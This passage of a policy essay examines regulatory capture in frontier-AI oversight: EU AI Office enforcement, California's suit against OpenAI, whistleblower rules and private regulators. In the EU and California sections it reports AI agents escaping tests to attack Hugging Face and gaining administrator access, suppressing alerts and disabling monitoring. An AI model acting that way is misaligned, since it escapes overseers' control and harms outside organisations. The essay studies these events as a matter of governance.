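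Pay explains part of the shortage. Transformer found that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. The office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, so some candidates take other jobs while they wait. At least two of its staff left for AISI in 2025. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Its new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in European telecoms policy, but had not previously worked directly on AI safety.

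The Commission has tried to fill the gap. The Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that it was adding 38 people to the office. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that it had also appointed a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. Under the AI Act, the panel can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, so people outside the Commission can raise a problem themselves. A separate pay scale for technical jobs would probably help more, because a part-time panel cannot read a developer's files every week.

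Technical experts can't protect a regulator from capture if its managers ignore them, as managers at the Federal Aviation Administration did over the 737 MAX's rudder cables. An agency can make its experts harder to ignore by publishing their advice, or at least by recording every case in which a manager rejects it.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its models, order changes to them, restrict their sale and impose fines. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Delaying a launch to keep a promise would often cost more than the Californian fine but less than the European one, so the European fine gives the developer a stronger financial reason to keep the promise.

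Just before the office's new enforcement powers took effect, an official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that it wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. This could be an early sign of capture, but it could also be good practice. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argue that regulators get better results if they start with persuasion and punish companies only when persuasion fails. The approach depends on the regulator actually escalating, because companies cooperate when they expect penalties to get worse if they don't.

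So far the office has taken the first step, sending formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents developers before the office, describes its earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

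The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' attacks on other organisations. It reportedly asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An official said both companies had briefed the Commission before they went public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both, possibly not until January. The Commission would confirm only that it was studying the companies' answers.

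The companies may reply that the law does not apply. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape from a test. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Commission has two good arguments that the Act applies. Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, and one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. If the Commission accepted a broad exemption after lobbying and gave no convincing legal reason, that would be strong evidence of capture.

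Political pressure could have the same effect. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". If the Commission backed down to avoid tariffs, it would be responding to a government, but companies can lobby that government too.

The office also has to enforce standards that the companies partly wrote. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers still decide what counts as safe, what makes a test conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes publishing a list of these choices and requiring each developer to state its position on them. Officials could then compare companies and ask why one had stopped testing sooner than the rest, though this would not force any company to choose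 well. Uuk describes an open letter that goes further, calling on the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema, of the software company Veeam, who expects the first year to bring more corrective orders than large fines. A low number of fines in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that companies had captured the office. Better evidence would come from the content of its orders and whether companies obeyed them.

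### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Courts can weaken two conditions for capture, the information gap and regular contact between officials and the companies they oversee. A judge can order a company to produce its internal documents and, unlike a specialist regulator, does not have to work with the same few companies every week.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls this the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The first claim relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably endangers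 or interferes with a whole community.

California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, which made the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says the company reported losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that OpenAI disclosed in October that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

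OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singled the company out. His objection has some merit, since Anthropic's models also breached three organisations, but a company can be liable for careless testing even if its rivals were careless too. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new system for disclosing misbehaviour. The state disputes OpenAI's account of its openness. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the company had not answered its detailed questions about the attacks (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*).

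Both legal claims can cover conduct that SB 53 may not. SB 53 mostly requires a developer to follow its own framework. If that framework has no specific rule on isolating test environments, a developer that uses a badly isolated one has broken no promise, and it may have nothing to report if the resulting attack injures nobody. The test in nuisance law is whether the developer's conduct was reasonable, whatever its framework says, so a company cannot escape the claim by writing a vaguer framework. Florida made similar use of general law earlier in 2026, when it sued OpenAI for negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance over harm to ChatGPT users, as ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports.

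The breadth of these laws makes the outcome hard to predict. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it thought nuisance law should not cover the sale of lawful products. California's courts are more receptive to such claims, and Bonta is challenging the way OpenAI ran its tests, which looks more like a traditional nuisance than selling a product does. But he has to show a threat to the public at large, and the best-documented victim is a single company.

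The penalty depends on how the court counts violations, because the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each one. If the court counted 80 incidents and held both named OpenAI entities liable, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading message to a customer, as California courts did in a surgical mesh case in which Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profit from the alleged misconduct. He has asked the court to order safer testing too, which could change more than a penalty would.

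Lawsuits are a slow safeguard because they usually follow a harm and take years, and they often end in a settlement that keeps the documents private. Attorneys general also face political pressure. AI companies have helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, and the state attracted about 90% of American venture capital in the industry in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued anyway, which is some evidence that the industry has not captured his office, although his office has taken no public position on whether OpenAI broke SB 53 in February.

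### Employees who know what the documents leave out

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on their response to the report.

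SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who discovers a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and the September 2025 amendments removed protection for contractors. Covered employees can safely disclose a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, but not to outside evaluators. SB 53 might therefore not have protected the conversations with outside safety organisations that, according to two of the researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, led to their dismissal. Legislators could extend the protection to disclosures made to evaluators who have agreed to keep trade secrets confidential.

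No employee is publicly known to have used SB 53's protections. This could mean companies have behaved well, staff are afraid, or the process is working in private. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports he receives, so outsiders should at least learn how many there are.

Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that protecting whistleblowers has a limited effect on its own. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that employees exposed about 17% of them. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference may have other causes, but rewards probably help, since most of the named whistleblowers lost their jobs or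 had their duties changed.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. Under the False Claims Act, the federal law behind most of those health-care cases, a successful whistleblower usually receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The same percentage of a $1 million fine would be $150,000 to $300,000, which is little to someone whose shares in the company may be worth several million dollars. A reward would work better with larger fines, and it would have to exclude information that could help someone build a weapon.

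European law makes it easier to stay anonymous. The AI Office's whistleblower tool lets staff and contractors of AI companies send a report and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. But if only five people at a company knew about a test, managers might still guess which of them had reported it.

### Giving public-interest groups a seat

Ayres and Braithwaite advised regulators to start with persuasion, but they saw that a regulator who cooperates with the same companies for years may start excusing them. Their remedy, which they called tripartism, adds a public-interest group as a third party. The group gets the information the regulator has, takes part in the regulator's negotiations with a company, and has the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the agency, and the group could see when an official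 was too lenient.

The frontier-AI laws grant very little of this.

| Right under tripartism | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's information | Published frameworks and transparency reports only | Some published summaries; most of the AI Office's files stay confidential |
| A seat in negotiations | None | None in individual cases, though an Advisory Forum gives general advice |
| The right to enforce | None; only the attorney general can seek the penalty | None, though companies that build on a model can file a complaint about its developer |

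Help Net Security notes that the EU's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. A hospital that buys a product built on one of these models may have to rely on the product's maker to complain, and the maker may not want to offend the developer that supplies its model.

The Advisory Forum is a modest start. According to Uuk, it held its second meeting in November and elected two chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-liberties group, and one from a Portuguese AI company. Civil-society groups had earlier complained about delays in setting up the forum. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* warned that such groups have uncertain funding and need predictable dates to plan their work.

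Workplace safety regulation offers some evidence that a third party strengthens enforcement. In 1991 the economist David Weil found that American safety inspectors visited unionised workplaces more often than others, examined them more thoroughly and imposed higher penalties. Workers there had representatives who could call inspectors and accompany them on visits. Unionised workplaces may also have differed in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with the theory of tripartism. In AI, outsiders with no formal role, such as AI Lab Watch and the Midas Project, have already found several of the main problems.

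The right to sue would give such groups more influence. The US Clean Water Act lets citizens sue a polluter after giving notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case diligently. Since the 1980s, environmental groups have brought many of these suits using pollution figures that companies had to file publicly. A similar clause in SB 53 would have let the Midas Project ask a judge whether OpenAI had broken its framework, instead of waiting for the attorney general. The clause would also invite weak lawsuits over paperwork, so a legislature might limit suits to broken safety commitments and make plaintiffs who bring frivolous claims pay the other side's legal costs.

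### Recording contacts and limiting job moves

Nobody outside the negotiations knows who asked Senator Wiener to remove the audit requirement from SB 53. At the US Federal Communications Commission, anyone who privately argues a case to officials about a pending rule normally has to file a public summary within two business days. Opponents can read it and reply before the commission decides. A legislature could require the same of companies, advocacy groups and the governor's staff while a bill is pending.

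Disclosure removes some of the secrecy that lets a company tell officials one thing and the public another. It would not reveal unspoken understandings, and lobbyists have an incentive to write vague summaries. The FCC tightened its disclosure rule in 2011 because too many filings gave little detail about what visitors had argued.

Limits on officials moving to industry jobs are meant to keep the hope of such a job from distorting their decisions. The evidence that this hope distorts decisions is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to law firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms defending the commission's targets had mostly enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to advertise their skill.

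Strict limits on moving between government and industry could also make it harder to recruit AI experts to public jobs. Suppose an engineer earns $100,000 at the AI Office and could earn $1 million at a laboratory. Barring her from any AI company for a year after she leaves could cost her $900,000, which might deter her from taking the public job at all. The UK institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and a ban on recruits from industry would have kept both out. A narrower rule would let former officials do research at a company but forbid them to lobby their old agency or work on a case they had handled. New recruits could stay out of decisions about a former employer and sell their shares in it.

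### Paying private regulators to stay alert

Governments that cannot hire enough testers may let private regulators do some of the testing. In a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every developer must use one of them. This could reduce the information gap if private regulators competed to invent better tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model in *Both Eyes Open* to study how the government should pay these regulators.

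Each regulator in the model first decides whether to invest in good tests. Investing costs 1 unit and gives the regulator a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a regulator that does not invest catches nobody. Companies see this decision before choosing how to behave. A government could pay a bounty each time a regulator catches an unsafe company. Or it could pay every regulator and take the money back from any that failed to catch an unsafe company, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant incentive". With a payment of 1.2 units, a regulator earns the following.

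| How companies behave | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, no investment | Vigilant, good tests | Vigilant, no investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safely only if the regulator has invested | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Bounties for catching unsafe companies fail because good tests deter companies from behaving unsafely. The regulator that paid for the tests then has nobody to catch and loses money, so it stops investing in them, and the companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant incentive, the same regulator earns 0.2 for deterring unsafe behavior.

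The other rows show the limits of this solution. When companies are always safe, a regulator earns more by not investing, so it may grow complacent. When they are always unsafe, a regulator must catch both competing companies to keep its payment and has only a 36% chance of doing so, so the government would have to pay more than about 2.8 units to make good tests worthwhile. Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments lead to over-regulation where the risks are low.

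The model leaves out much of what makes capture likely. Its regulators do not lose clients by being strict, and its companies do not lobby the government or offer anyone a job. It also has 50 companies and 50 regulators that learn by copying successful ones, whereas frontier AI has a handful of each. Above all, the government must be able to find out later what a regulator missed, so private regulators cannot replace public testers. With catastrophic risks, the government could find out only after the disaster. Near misses would be a better basis for taking money back, if companies had to report them.

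The argument against bounties also applies to public agencies. A parliament that judged the AI Office by the fines it collected would be tempted to cut the office's budget as soon as companies began to comply, even though their compliance would mean the office was doing its job.

### Capture by donors and advocates

Companies can influence all of these safeguards. They can fund friendly civil-society groups, hire away good testers, and praise the private regulators that ask the least of them. Wealthy donors and safety advocates can do much the same. A rule that served a donor's beliefs at the public's expense would be a bad rule, even though it would not strictly count as regulatory capture, which requires influence from industry.

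The concern is reasonable. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, has a stake in Anthropic through his own foundation. Some of the press has similar ties. Transformer's article on the AI Office's hiring problems quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules and gives money to Transformer's publisher. Transformer disclosed the link, and official figures support the article's main point about staffing. But officials who read only sources with such ties would hear one side, as would officials who read only the companies' letters.

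Ayres and Braithwaite proposed using competition to keep the third party honest. If one group became too close to a company, or so hostile that it blocked every sensible compromise, a rival group could challenge it for the seat. This requires rivals that can afford to take part. Groups without rich donors often cannot, as the letter published by Statewatch shows, so a forum open to everyone may fill up with people paid by companies or foundations. California's utilities regulator partly addresses this problem by making utilities cover the costs of consumer groups that contribute substantially to a decision, whether or not the utilities like what the groups said. A similar fund for AI would let groups take part without rich donors, though officials would have to judge which contributions deserved payment, and might favour the groups that criticised them least.

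Disclosure rules should also cover advocates and donors, because someone who wants to know why a law changed needs to see a foundation's requests as well as a company's.

### The cost of keeping companies away

If companies were kept out of rule-making altogether, as some people would prefer in order to prevent capture, officials would write rules about models they had never seen inside. They might, for example, require an open-weight developer to monitor copies it cannot reach. Such mistakes would harm companies, and also the public, because a rule aimed at the wrong danger does not reduce the real one.

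Close contact between inspectors and developers also carries risks. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena. Bank supervisors have long worked this way. In 2009 the New York branch of the US Federal Reserve asked the finance professor David Beim why its examiners had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He found that they often deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up, and one person told him that capture set in within weeks of an examiner's arrival. An EU team in San Francisco could become deferential in the same way, since its members would see the people they inspected every day and might hope to work with them later.

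The EU could reduce this risk by moving inspectors to a different company every year or two, and by having a second team in Brussels, which has no regular contact with the company, review their conclusions. The EU would lose some expertise with each move, because inspectors need months to understand a company's systems. But they would arrive at the next company knowing how its rival ran the same tests, so they would be harder to persuade that a better test was impossible.
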